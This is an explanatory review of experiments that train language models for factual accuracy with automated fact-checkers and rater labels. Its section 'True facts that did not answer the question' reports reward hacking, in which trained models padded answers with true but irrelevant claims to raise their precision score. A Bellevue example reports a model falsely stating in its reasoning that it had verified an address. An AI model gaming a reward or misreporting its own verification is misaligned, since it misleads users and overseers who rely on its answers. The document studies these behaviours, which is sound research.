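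According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. SAFE cost about one-twentieth as much as the annotators.

If the sample is typical, the annotators were right in at most 24% of the disagreements, which made up 28% of all facts. Even if the annotators and SAFE were right whenever they agreed, the annotators' accuracy was at most about 79%, while SAFE's could have been as high as 93%. The annotators' upper limit is close to the accuracy of DeepMind's crowdworkers in the later study.

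Wei and colleagues described this as "superhuman" performance. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, objected that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". VentureBeat agreed that the comparison needed expert fact-checkers and more information about the annotators' qualifications, pay and methods. Marcus is right about the label, but crowdworkers are a relevant comparison for the rater-limit hypothesis because companies use people like them to produce much of their training data.

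SAFE's advantage also depends on the material. Huang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 on claims from long research reports written by AI. It correctly classified only 55.9% of them as supported or unsupported, less than the roughly 59% it would have scored by calling every claim supported. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because it looks for a short extract that confirms each claim, while the evidence for a scientific statement may be spread over a whole paper. A program that read and queried complete documents scored 83.4% with the same language model, at $1.16 per claim.

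Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested a version of SAFE on choosing the better of two answers, the task that raters perform in training. They generated 100 pairs of similar answers and planted one to three factual errors in one answer of each pair. Because they knew where the errors were, they did not need a better group of raters to establish the truth.

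Three non-expert annotators called a tie 18% of the time. When they chose, they picked the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time. Counting each tie as half a success gives an accuracy of about 72%. This is well above chance, so even ordinary raters' comparisons contain a usable but noisy signal about facts.

When GPT-4o was simply told to pick the better answer, it was right 63% of the time, and adding the fact-checking procedure raised this to 81%. But with a more detailed instruction, which included writing its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without search, and search added only two percentage points. Giving GPT-4o a search tool without the claim-by-claim procedure did not noticeably improve its accuracy. As with DeepMind's raters, access to search was not enough without a good method for using it.

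### From better labels to a better model

These experiments confirm the premise of the rater-limit hypothesis that ordinary raters make many factual mistakes and that evidence, practice or an AI fact-checker can reduce them. But none of the researchers trained a language model on the improved labels and compared it with one trained on the original labels. Raising rater accuracy from 75% to 91% might greatly reduce hallucination, or it might have little effect because the penalty for errors is too small or the model can't identify which of its own claims are doubtful.

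DeepMind's labels also differ somewhat from those used in training on human feedback, because they mark single sentences as accurate or inaccurate instead of comparing whole answers. A developer would have to decide how much one false sentence should count against an answer that is otherwise more helpful, and that decision sets the penalty c.

The combined method would require a lot of human labor. People judged only 15% of the sentences, but each of those needed several ratings at about four minutes apiece. At that rate, a ten-sentence answer would take roughly half an hour of human work, more than three times as long as a biography took in the study by Min and colleagues. Some of the researchers behind the DeepMind work have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million, whose first goal is to build better judges by combining people and AI. Most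 of the experiments that trained models for factual accuracy avoided this labor by using an automated fact-checker's verdicts as the reward instead of human ratings.

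## Llama models tuned on automated factuality preferences

In November 2023, Tian and colleagues trained small Llama models to prefer the more accurate of two answers, using labels generated by a program. Compared with Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, the models trained on labels based on Wikipedia had a 58% lower error rate on biographies and a 40% lower rate on medical questions. Labels that drew on no outside source also reduced errors, which counts against the idea that hallucination arises because raters can't check facts.

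Cost was one reason to avoid human labels. Eric Mitchell, one of the experiment's two lead researchers, gave another in his dissertation: annotators often prefer an eloquent answer to a more factual one. In the toy calculation, this preference would mean a low penalty for errors, no matter how well raters could check them.

### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The researchers sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 common medical conditions, they used six questions and sampled six answers to each question. A program scored every biography and answer for truthfulness. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one became the preferred response, and the researchers discarded ties. Ten responses make 45 pairs and six make 15, so this gave up to 13,320 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers.

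They first trained each model to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad. Then they trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from earlier in 2023 that needs no separate reward model. For the model that best meets the usual objective, the reward minus the β-weighted penalty for drift, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

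The reward can therefore be read off the language model itself, from how much more likely it makes an answer than the starting model did. The last term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the formula that links rewards to a rater's choice gives the loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

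At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. The loss doesn't depend on how many more errors the rejected answer has, so a biography preferred for having one fewer error counts as much as one with ten fewer.

### One biography and two scorers

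Tian's team illustrate the scoring with a biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist born in Paris in 1951. He is a cellist and was born there in 1955. For both scorers, GPT-3.5 first splits the text into individual claims.

The Wikipedia-based scorer is FActScore, the automated fact-checker from the study of human-checked biographies. A small Llama model trained for fact-checking labels each claim as supported or not by the Wikipedia article, and the biography's score is the share of supported claims.

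For the reference-free scorer, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question has to be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might produce "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would lower the score even if the model consistently answers "cello" when asked about the instrument. Llama-1 then answers the question 20 times, a program groups the matching answers, and the share in the largest group becomes the claim's score. The biography's score is the average of its claims' scores. The counts in this table are invented for illustration.

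| Claim | FActScore | Commonest of 20 answers | Reference-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1951 | Unsupported | "1955", 11 times | 0.55 |
| Born in Paris | Supported | "Paris", 16 times | 0.80 |
| Plays the flute | Unsupported | "The cello", 19 times | 0.95 |
| Whole biography | 0.33 | | 0.77 |

The claim about the flute is false but gets the highest reference-free score, because the most common answer does not have to match the claim. A biography with all three facts right would also score 0.77. So the reference-free scorer, as Tian and colleagues describe it, gives higher scores to answers that keep to subjects on which the model answers consistently, and is more likely to be right, without checking directly for errors.

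Both scorers work only during training. The finished models answer closed-book, which removes the confusion between search and evidence that affected WebGPT.

### Fewer errors from both kinds of label

The test covered 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for models based on Llama-2, as FActScore counted them.

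| Version of Llama-2 | Biographies: correct, incorrect | Accuracy | Medical: correct, incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.03, 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63, 5.50 | 63.6% |
| Imitation only | 12.19, 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75, 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Wikipedia-based labels | 17.06, 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53, 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Reference-free labels | 11.31, 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41, 4.80 | 70.4% |

The headline reductions are measured from the first row to the third. The error rate fell from 25.2% to 10.5% on biographies and from 36.4% to 21.7% on medical questions.

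Tian's team used FActScore both to train the Wikipedia-based version and to score it, so they also hired people to count errors using the Wikipedia article. For the models based on Llama-1, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The gain measured by FActScore was about the same on biographies, but on medical questions it was 27 percentage points, compared with 18 in the human ratings, so FActScore probably overstated the medical gain. The human check matters less for the reference-free version, because FActScore wasn't used to train it.

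The comparison with Llama-2-chat is a much weaker test of raters, because Meta trained that model for general helpfulness on all sorts of requests, while the tuned models were trained only on the two kinds of question in the test. The gains were smaller when Tian's team applied the same tuning to Llama-2-chat. Wikipedia-based labels lowered its error rate by 33% on biographies and 13% on medical questions, while reference-free labels lowered it by 25% and 2%.

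Accuracy also depends heavily on which people the model is asked about. Everyone in the biography test was well known and had a Wikipedia page. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat on people ranging from famous to very obscure, and its accuracy was 38.6%. The fact-checking also differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 36 points.

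### A gain without a source

In biographies, Llama-2 trained only by imitation made 5.19 errors on average. Training on Wikipedia-based labels reduced this to 2.00 and training on reference-free labels to 2.06, so nearly all of the reduction was possible without consulting a source. Using Wikipedia mainly added correct detail, with 17 correct claims per biography compared with 11 for the reference-free labels. Wikipedia made more difference to errors on medical questions, where the reference-free labels achieved about 60% of the Wikipedia-based reduction for Llama-2 and none of it for Llama-1, whose errors rose slightly.

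The scorer has no access to facts, so better access to them can't explain the gain it produced. GPT-3.5 saw every claim and could in principle have added some knowledge of its own, but its job was to split and rephrase text. When the researchers also used it to group the answers, the resulting models did worse than those tuned using simple word matching, with 79% accuracy on biographies compared with 84%.

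Perhaps the model already had some information about how confident it was in each detail, but nothing in its training had rewarded it for using that information. If so, earlier training failed because it rewarded the wrong thing, and giving human raters a search engine might not have fixed the problem.

A defender of the rater-limit hypothesis could reply that the scorer is just a checker that takes less work. Inconsistent answers suggest errors, and a human rater reading one fluent biography can't see the inconsistency. On this view, the scorer raises the catch rate d without looking anything up, and the old feedback failed because its judges missed the errors.

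Both accounts could be true, and the experiment can't separate them, but some independent evidence supports the view that the information was already in the model. DoLa, a technique that uses no factuality labels, changes only how a finished model picks its words, by contrasting the predictions of its different layers. It cut errors per biography from 12.2 to 3.8 on Llama-1, though it did not help with Llama-2's biographies. One of the published samples is also suggestive. The imitation-only model wrote that the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while both tuned versions correctly gave Aden, in Yemen. One sample could be luck, but the reference-free labels can't have supplied that fact from outside the model.

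The scorers also changed the penalty for errors. Human raters who like detail can reward an extra claim whatever its chance of being right. FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, so an extra claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than that share. In a biography with seven of ten claims supported, an eleventh would need a better than 70% chance.

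The experiment lacks a model trained on human preferences between the same answers. There were only 2,960 training biographies. At the earlier human fact-checking study's rates of $4 and nine minutes per biography, having people check them all would cost about $12,000 and take 440 hours. A second set of labels from unaided raters would cost less. Training one model on each set of labels would show how much the ability to check facts contributed.

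### Demonstrations of things the model does not know

If models have usable signs that they don't know something, some part of their training may teach them to ignore those signs. Schulman blamed much of this on demonstrations in an April 2023 public lecture, available as Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

In his argument, as The Decoder reported it, the model's knowledge is a graph of facts fixed in pre-training. If a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi", the model has that fact, so it learns to state what it knows. If another asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, *Solo*, was not in the pre-training data, the model learns to answer without knowing, even though the demonstration is correct. Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, and OpenAI gave a shorter version when it announced ChatGPT.

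Schulman also repeated that raters have limited knowledge, and added that training on their approval rewards what sounds right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) argued that reinforcement learning is the remedy for bad demonstrations because the model writes its own answers, and made-up ones get low scores in the long run since they are usually wrong. But this works only if the scorer recognises a made-up answer.

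One reader objected that InstructGPT's demonstration-trained models had hallucinated less than the models trained further on rankings. But that measurement covered tasks with a supplied text, where the demonstrator and the model have the same information. Goldberg's argument concerns questions the model must answer from memory. Other readers asked why training on the *Solo* example wouldn't just teach the model the title.

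In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2. They collected short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and sampled 170 answers to each from the untuned model. If none was right, they labelled the fact unknown. They then trained versions of the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

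The model did learn the new facts, but much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already had, and at a cost. Across all the training runs, a simple formula fitted its accuracy on new questions well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. The damage reached facts that the model had been sure of. After long training on unknown facts alone, it answered only 56% of the questions that the untuned model had reliably got right, down from 96% early in the same training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set, which suggests that the model had picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for a different mechanism, in which newly learned names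 become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Stopping training early avoided nearly all the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Replacing the answers that contained those facts with "I don't know" also worked. When half the training set was unknown to the model, the version that stopped early got 43 of every 100 questions right and 57 wrong. After the replacement, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined the rest. Gekhman's team tested one model on one-line answers, so the size of the effect in a chat assistant is uncertain. But their experiment was unusually well controlled, and every training answer was true.

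### Accurate labels and a mistaken reward model

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model answers an unfamiliar question with a "blind guess", the response that would have done best on average over the unfamiliar examples in its training. They tested this on Llama-2 with multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions were spread evenly too. When the researchers labelled all the unfamiliar training questions B or C, its guesses shifted to those letters.

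Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. When a correct answer scored 2 and a wrong answer or abstention scored −3, the model guessed when it didn't know. Random guessing among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining. When abstention scored 0 instead, the model abstained. The judge was equally accurate in both cases, and only the score for abstaining differed.

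Kang's team found that reward models, which are also language models, make the same kind of blind guess. If a reward model's training data gives high scores to accurate but unfamiliar details, it learns to score unfamiliar details highly in general, including false ones. The language model trained with that reward model then learns to produce such details.

To test this, Kang and colleagues trained two reward models for biographies and film plots. One learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, and the other from answers written by Llama-2 7B, the reward model's own base model. They scored both sets with FActScore, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. Llama-2 is mostly wrong when it writes about unfamiliar subjects, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar details low scores.

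| Training of the language model | True claims in biographies | True claims in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama-2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The same fact-checker supplied the labels for both reward models, so its accuracy can't account for the difference between the last two rows. The reward model may therefore be another bottleneck. Even if raters checked every fact, a reward model that doesn't encode the same facts could still score fabricated claims too highly. However, the second reward model was also trained on answers much like the ones it would later score, and that alone may explain part of the gain.

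### More factual training text and less factual models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make it much less accurate. Giving Llama-2 7B retrieved documents raised its accuracy on biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then used these more accurate biographies to train closed-book versions of the same model.

| Training of the closed-book model | Accuracy | Correct claims | Errors |
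|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitates the retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Prefers its own more accurate biographies, by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Prefers retrieval-assisted biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The drop from imitation is small, but in the last row the model's errors increased by about half. This happened even though the preferred biographies were on average much more accurate than the rejected ones, which is what a rater with perfect access to facts would aim for. Lin's team conclude that the retrieved text contained facts the model did not know, and that training pushed it to produce details of that kind. The preferred and rejected texts also came from different sources, so the model may have learned to copy the detailed style of the retrieval-assisted ones without learning anything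 about truth. Under either explanation, a model learns accuracy from comparisons most reliably when it could have written both answers from memory.

The group then repeated the comparison with Llama-2 70B and 3,200 human demonstrations from Open Assistant, a public collection of instructions and replies. When trained on the human answers, the model averaged 21.1 correct claims and 26.8 errors per biography. When trained on its own answers to the same instructions, it averaged 19.6 correct claims and 20.6 errors. The human demonstrations therefore led to 1.5 more correct claims per biography, but also about six more errors. Unlike Gekhman's team, Lin and colleagues did not measure which facts the model knew, so part of this difference may reflect the length and style of the human answers.

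Preference training for helpfulness raised errors from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography, while correct claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6. The model rated its own answers without fact-checking and gave longer ones higher ratings. Adding preference pairs from a fact-checker reduced errors to 30.3. The full FLAME method also replaced the human demonstrations with the model's own answers for instructions that called for facts. It produced 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 errors, and was judged about as helpful as the version without fact-checking. In these biographies, changing the demonstrations and checking the preferences both reduced errors, but even together they did not remove all the errors that training for helpfulness had added.

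### Correcting only what the model knows

Xie and colleagues built this lesson into a system for correcting answers. They trained a fact-checker, FENCE, on public datasets of human verdicts. It checks each claim against web search results, Wikipedia and a database of facts. When FENCE marks a claim as false, the system prompts the model, without showing it any sources, to judge whether the claim is factual. If the model answers "unknown", the model must delete the claim. Otherwise, it corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation. FENCE then scores the original and revised answers, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better ones.

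The study compared several versions of this training on Llama-3-8B-chat, using biographies of 100 people.

| Training | Correct claims | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.83 | 17.16 | 51.0% |
| Tian's method, with untrained Llama-3 as the checker | 18.77 | 13.34 | 58.5% |
| Tian's method, with FENCE as the checker | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.9% |
| FENCE, correcting every false claim | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.4% |
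| FENCE, deleting claims the model does not know about | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.4% |

The second and third rows are close to a clean test of the rater-limit hypothesis, with a program in place of the rater. Both use the same starting model and training method, and differ mainly in that the third has a better checker with more sources. On a separate benchmark, FENCE was 74.7% accurate as a checker, compared with 66.4% for the untrained Llama-3. The better checker raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.4 points, a modest addition to the 7.5 points already gained with the weaker one. The final measurement used the same search tools as FENCE, which may have slightly inflated the FENCE-trained model's result.

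The last two rows differ only in the rule about unknown facts, which added only one point. The difference is probably real, because its size and direction were about the same when the researchers varied the number of preferred answers per prompt. But it is far smaller than the damage in the FLAME and PaLM 2 experiments. Correcting a few claims in an answer the model wrote itself introduces much less unfamiliar material than training on someone else's text.

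Most of the improvement seems to have come from the model becoming more selective. After the full training, it wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones. It also more often declined to write about obscure people at all, although nobody had labelled any answer "I don't know".

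## Reinforcement learning against a live fact-checker

In the Llama experiments, fact-checkers labelled a fixed set of answers and the models learned from those labels. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (August 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a fact-checker that searched the web and scored new answers as the model wrote them. Afterwards the model made half as many unsupported claims, even though it couldn't search when it answered. The experiment also showed a weakness in using factual precision as a goal, because the model could raise its score with true statements that had little to do with the question.

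### From two minutes to five seconds

This kind of training needs a score for every answer the model writes, and nobody can prepare the scores in advance because the answers change as the model learns. Meta's run used about 4,000 questions with four answers each. The original version of its fact-checker took about two minutes per answer, so checking all 16,000 answers one after another would have taken about 22 days.

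That fact-checker was VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed for a wider range of writing than biographies. FActScore, the checker in Tian's experiment, splits everything in a text into claims, which works badly for answers that mix facts with advice and opinions. VeriScore goes through an answer sentence by sentence and extracts only claims about events or states that a reliable source could confirm, so it would skip a comparison such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". It then sends each claim to Google as a query, and a language model reads the titles and short extracts of up to ten results and decides whether they support the claim.

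According to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), VeriScore checks a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims with 14 calls to a language model to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more calls to judge the results. Most of these steps don't depend on one another, so Chen and colleagues extracted claims from all the sentences at once, then ran all the searches at once, then judged all the claims at once. They used eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The average time per answer fell to under five seconds, or about 22 hours for 16,000 answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar speedup from running VeriScore's steps in parallel, from 234.5 seconds to 10.9.

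Making VeriScore faster doesn't fix its main limitation, which is that "unsupported" often doesn't mean false. When Song's team had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. One unsupported claim the team examined in GPT-4o's answers was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era. VeriScore puts contradicted claims in the same category as claims the results don't settle, so a model trained against it learns to avoid claims that are hard to confirm from a few lines of search results, including some true ones.

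### A reward with three parts

Chen and colleagues expected precision alone to be a poor target, since a model can reach 100% by stating one safe fact. Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to factual precision. The extra 1 prevents division by zero. The logarithm rewards detail, but each further supported claim adds less than the one before. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the reward depends on detail and on the judge's preference, respectively. The required format is a passage of reasoning followed by the answer, and a response that breaks it scores −1.

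The judge is a copy of the untrained model. It writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the answer it is judging, and picks the better one. It is instructed not to verify facts, so only VeriScore checks accuracy.

Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and another makes 5, all supported. Without the judge (μ = 0), their rewards are as follows.

| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
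|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 claims supported | 0.714 | 0.742 | 0.992 |
| 5 of 5 claims supported | 0.833 | 0.851 | 1.013 |
| Advantage of the short answer | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.021 |

At λ = 0.01, the short answer keeps nearly all of its advantage, and at λ = 0.1 the gap almost closes. Above about 0.12, the longer answer scores higher despite its five unsupported claims.

Like the penalty in the toy calculation, the weight on detail (λ) changes the threshold at which a guess is worthwhile. For the answer with 15 of 20 claims supported, one more claim raises the expected reward if its chance of support is above 71% when λ = 0, or above 63% when λ = 0.1. The threshold is much lower at the start of an answer. An answer with no claims gets zero from VeriScore, so a first claim is worth making however unlikely it is to be supported. VeriScore's part of the reward therefore encourages a model to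 drop doubtful details from a good answer, but never to say "I don't know" instead of answering.

### Results on six benchmarks

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and generated 7,000 training questions. For each of 3,000 questions, they sampled ten answers from the model, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model to imitate it. This supervised stage taught more than the format, because the prompt that produced the answers contained two handwritten examples of careful reasoning. In one, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the writer recalls that the rally began at around 7:30pm but is not sure, so leaves the time out.

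The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 questions. The model wrote four answers to each question, and training made answers that scored above the average of the four more likely and those below it less likely. The researchers also trained a separate version with DPO, the method Tian's team used. For this, they chose pairs of answers with the largest difference in precision and kept their lengths within 10% of each other, because more precise answers tend to be shorter and the model might otherwise learn only to write less.

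The six benchmarks required long factual answers, including biographies and explanations of objects and events. All versions answered closed-book. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a version's answers to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Supervised stage | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
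| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised stage, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Reinforcement learning reduced unsupported claims from 22.1 per answer in the original model to 10.8. The average precision of 68.1% is lower than the ratio of the average counts because averaging over answers and benchmarks gives short answers as much weight as long ones. Precision rose on all six benchmarks, by 19 to 33 points. It rose from 60.0% to 79.4% on LongFact, which asks about well-documented subjects, and from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies, where more than half of the claims still lacked support.

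Two answers about New York's Bellevue Hospital show the change. The original model wrote that the philosopher W. V. Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist and that the emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year. The trained model wrote that the department was one of the city's busiest and gave no figure. It also gave the hospital's street address. Its reasoning before the answer included a claim that it had previously verified the address, though it had no means of doing so.

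DPO reached almost the same precision as reinforcement learning, so checking answers live may not have mattered much for accuracy. A closer comparison is a reinforcement learning run that rewarded only precision, as the DPO labels did. That run reached 69.7% precision with 30.0 supported claims, about two points and four claims more than DPO. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's 43.5% of the time. With the judge's part added to the reward, the rate was 54.4%.

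Chen and colleagues had begun by testing two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers had trained both mainly on mathematics and code. Both had lower precision than their non-reasoning counterparts: QwQ 32B scored 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ made more supported claims than its counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), but R1 made fewer (27.0 against 30.7). In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) also found that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning increases hallucination.

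A program can mark mathematics and code almost perfectly, so this training had the accurate feedback that the rater-limit hypothesis requires, but on other subjects. That feedback did not make these models more careful about biographies and history. The comparison also shows that a judge can prefer less accurate answers when nobody looks up the facts. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers to its counterpart's 68% of the time and R1's to its counterpart's 55% of the time, although both reasoning models had lower precision than their counterparts.

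### True facts that did not answer the question

In an early experiment, the researchers asked the model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, that "specific details about his work are not readily available", and that it could provide information on immigration law. It then gave a long list of correct facts on that subject. VeriScore gave the answer a high precision score and counted many supported claims.

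This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It happens because, under the formula, a model with no information about Wildes gains nothing from saying so and little from guessing, but can score nearly full marks with safe statements about a related subject. *Core* (2024) had suggested a year earlier that a model could inflate its factual precision by stating obvious facts or repeating true ones.

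The researchers tested five versions of the reward, each applied after the supervised stage.

| What the reward included | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
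| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail without the judge produced the best factual scores but the least popular answers. Precision rose along with detail, even though a model that says more has more chances to make mistakes. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had filled them with general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the judge raised the win rate above 50%, but it fell below 50% again when they gave detail ten times as much weight. The main results come from the model that Meta reports as its best, which was trained with the precision and judge rewards but no separate reward for detail.

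Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found more examples when they retrained the model independently. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the retrained model replied that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. A relevant biography with seven of its ten claims supported would score 0.64, or 0.74 if the judge also preferred it, so at μ = 0.1 the judge's preference is too small to outweigh a large difference in precision. It can still affect which answer scores higher when their precision is similar, which may be why it worked in Meta's experiment.

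The run that produced the Suarez answer left out the judge, but a second run that included it behaved much the same. In the second run, 36% of the model's biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. This was at the low end of the range for the methods Amatya's team tested that wrote long answers, so the team's training may not have made irrelevant claims more common. VeriScore also counts repeated claims separately. The trained model's answer about Bellevue gave both the address and the founding year twice, so some of the increase in supported claims may be repetition.

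A human rater could see that the Wildes answer is unhelpful without doing any research, whereas checking every fact in it would turn up few errors. Fact-checking therefore has to supplement the rater's overall judgment of an answer. A developer who replaces that judgment with a fact-checker loses ordinary raters' skill at recognizing unhelpful answers.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

Amatya and colleagues had far less computing power than Meta. They trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general questions, compared with about 20 points on each in Meta's experiment. The number of supported claims fell. Amatya's team concluded that their results show what a tenth of the training can achieve and don't refute the method.

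Their tests on short questions are more worrying. Out of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the original Llama model declined 812, answered 34 correctly and got 154 wrong. After training, it declined 414, answered 52 correctly and got 534 wrong. Nearly all of this change happened in the supervised stage, which used Meta's own examples. Those examples were generated with a prompt to give as many specific details as possible, which may have taught the model to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined. A model can apparently become more selective about the details in a long answer without becoming more willing to admit that it doesn't know the answer to a short question.

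The other attempt was more successful. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different group, propose a pass-or-fail reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, but they also trained a version of Qwen3-8B against VeriScore for comparison. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers fell from 76.2% to 51.7%, and its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, fell by 22.8%. A VeriScore reward has therefore reduced errors in a second model, with a loss of helpfulness like the one Meta saw before it added the judge.

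### A better judge, but no raters to compare it with

Meta's model answered from memory, so search at answer time can't explain its improvement, as it might with WebGPT. The model already had the knowledge it needed to leave out many of its unsupported claims. It learned to leave them out through training with a judge that looked up each claim, which is consistent with the rater-limit hypothesis. But nearly half of the gain in precision, 10.9 of 23.1 points, appeared in the supervised stage, and could have come from either VeriScore's choice of examples or the prompt, which demonstrated how to leave out doubtful details.

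The evaluation was only partly independent of the training. For the final test, the researchers used different language models to extract and judge claims, and GPT-4o instead of Llama to compare answers. But both versions of VeriScore followed the same procedure and relied on Google's search results, so a habit that wrongly raised the score in training would probably also raise it in the test. Measured precision also depends on the evidence used. When Amatya's team checked biographies against the subjects' Wikipedia articles instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, roughly as much as Meta's training had raised it.

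No one checked the Meta model's answers by hand, and Chen and colleagues call the cost of doing so prohibitive. That is hard to accept for a final test, since checking usually costs $4 per answer and the project used 72 H100 chips during training.

Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims from the team's own models to check VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates applied to Meta's results, the evidence would support about eight of the original model's 22.1 "unsupported" claims and about four of the trained model's 10.8. The improvement would be smaller than it looks but still substantial.

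After training, about a third of the claims in an average answer still had no support. A fact-checker that seldom accepts a claim without evidence had examined every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, so missed errors, the cause the hypothesis proposes, are unlikely to account for most of these claims. Some were probably true, and the model may have had no sign that others were doubtful. The reward also doesn't discourage a claim with a good chance of being right. Longer training or a larger model might reduce the share further.

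The experiment lacks a version trained on feedback from people, or from any judge that could not check facts. Every reward the researchers tested included VeriScore. They could have removed it and kept the judge, which was told to ignore accuracy and so resembles an extreme case of a rater who cannot check facts. If the questions, starting model and amount of training were the same, the difference in errors between the versions with and without VeriScore would have shown how much of the gain came from checking. Human raters could not keep up with answers that change during training, but the researchers could have used reward models in their place, one trained on choices raters made with VeriScore's search results and one on choices made without them.

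## A pass-or-fail fact-check reward and learned abstention

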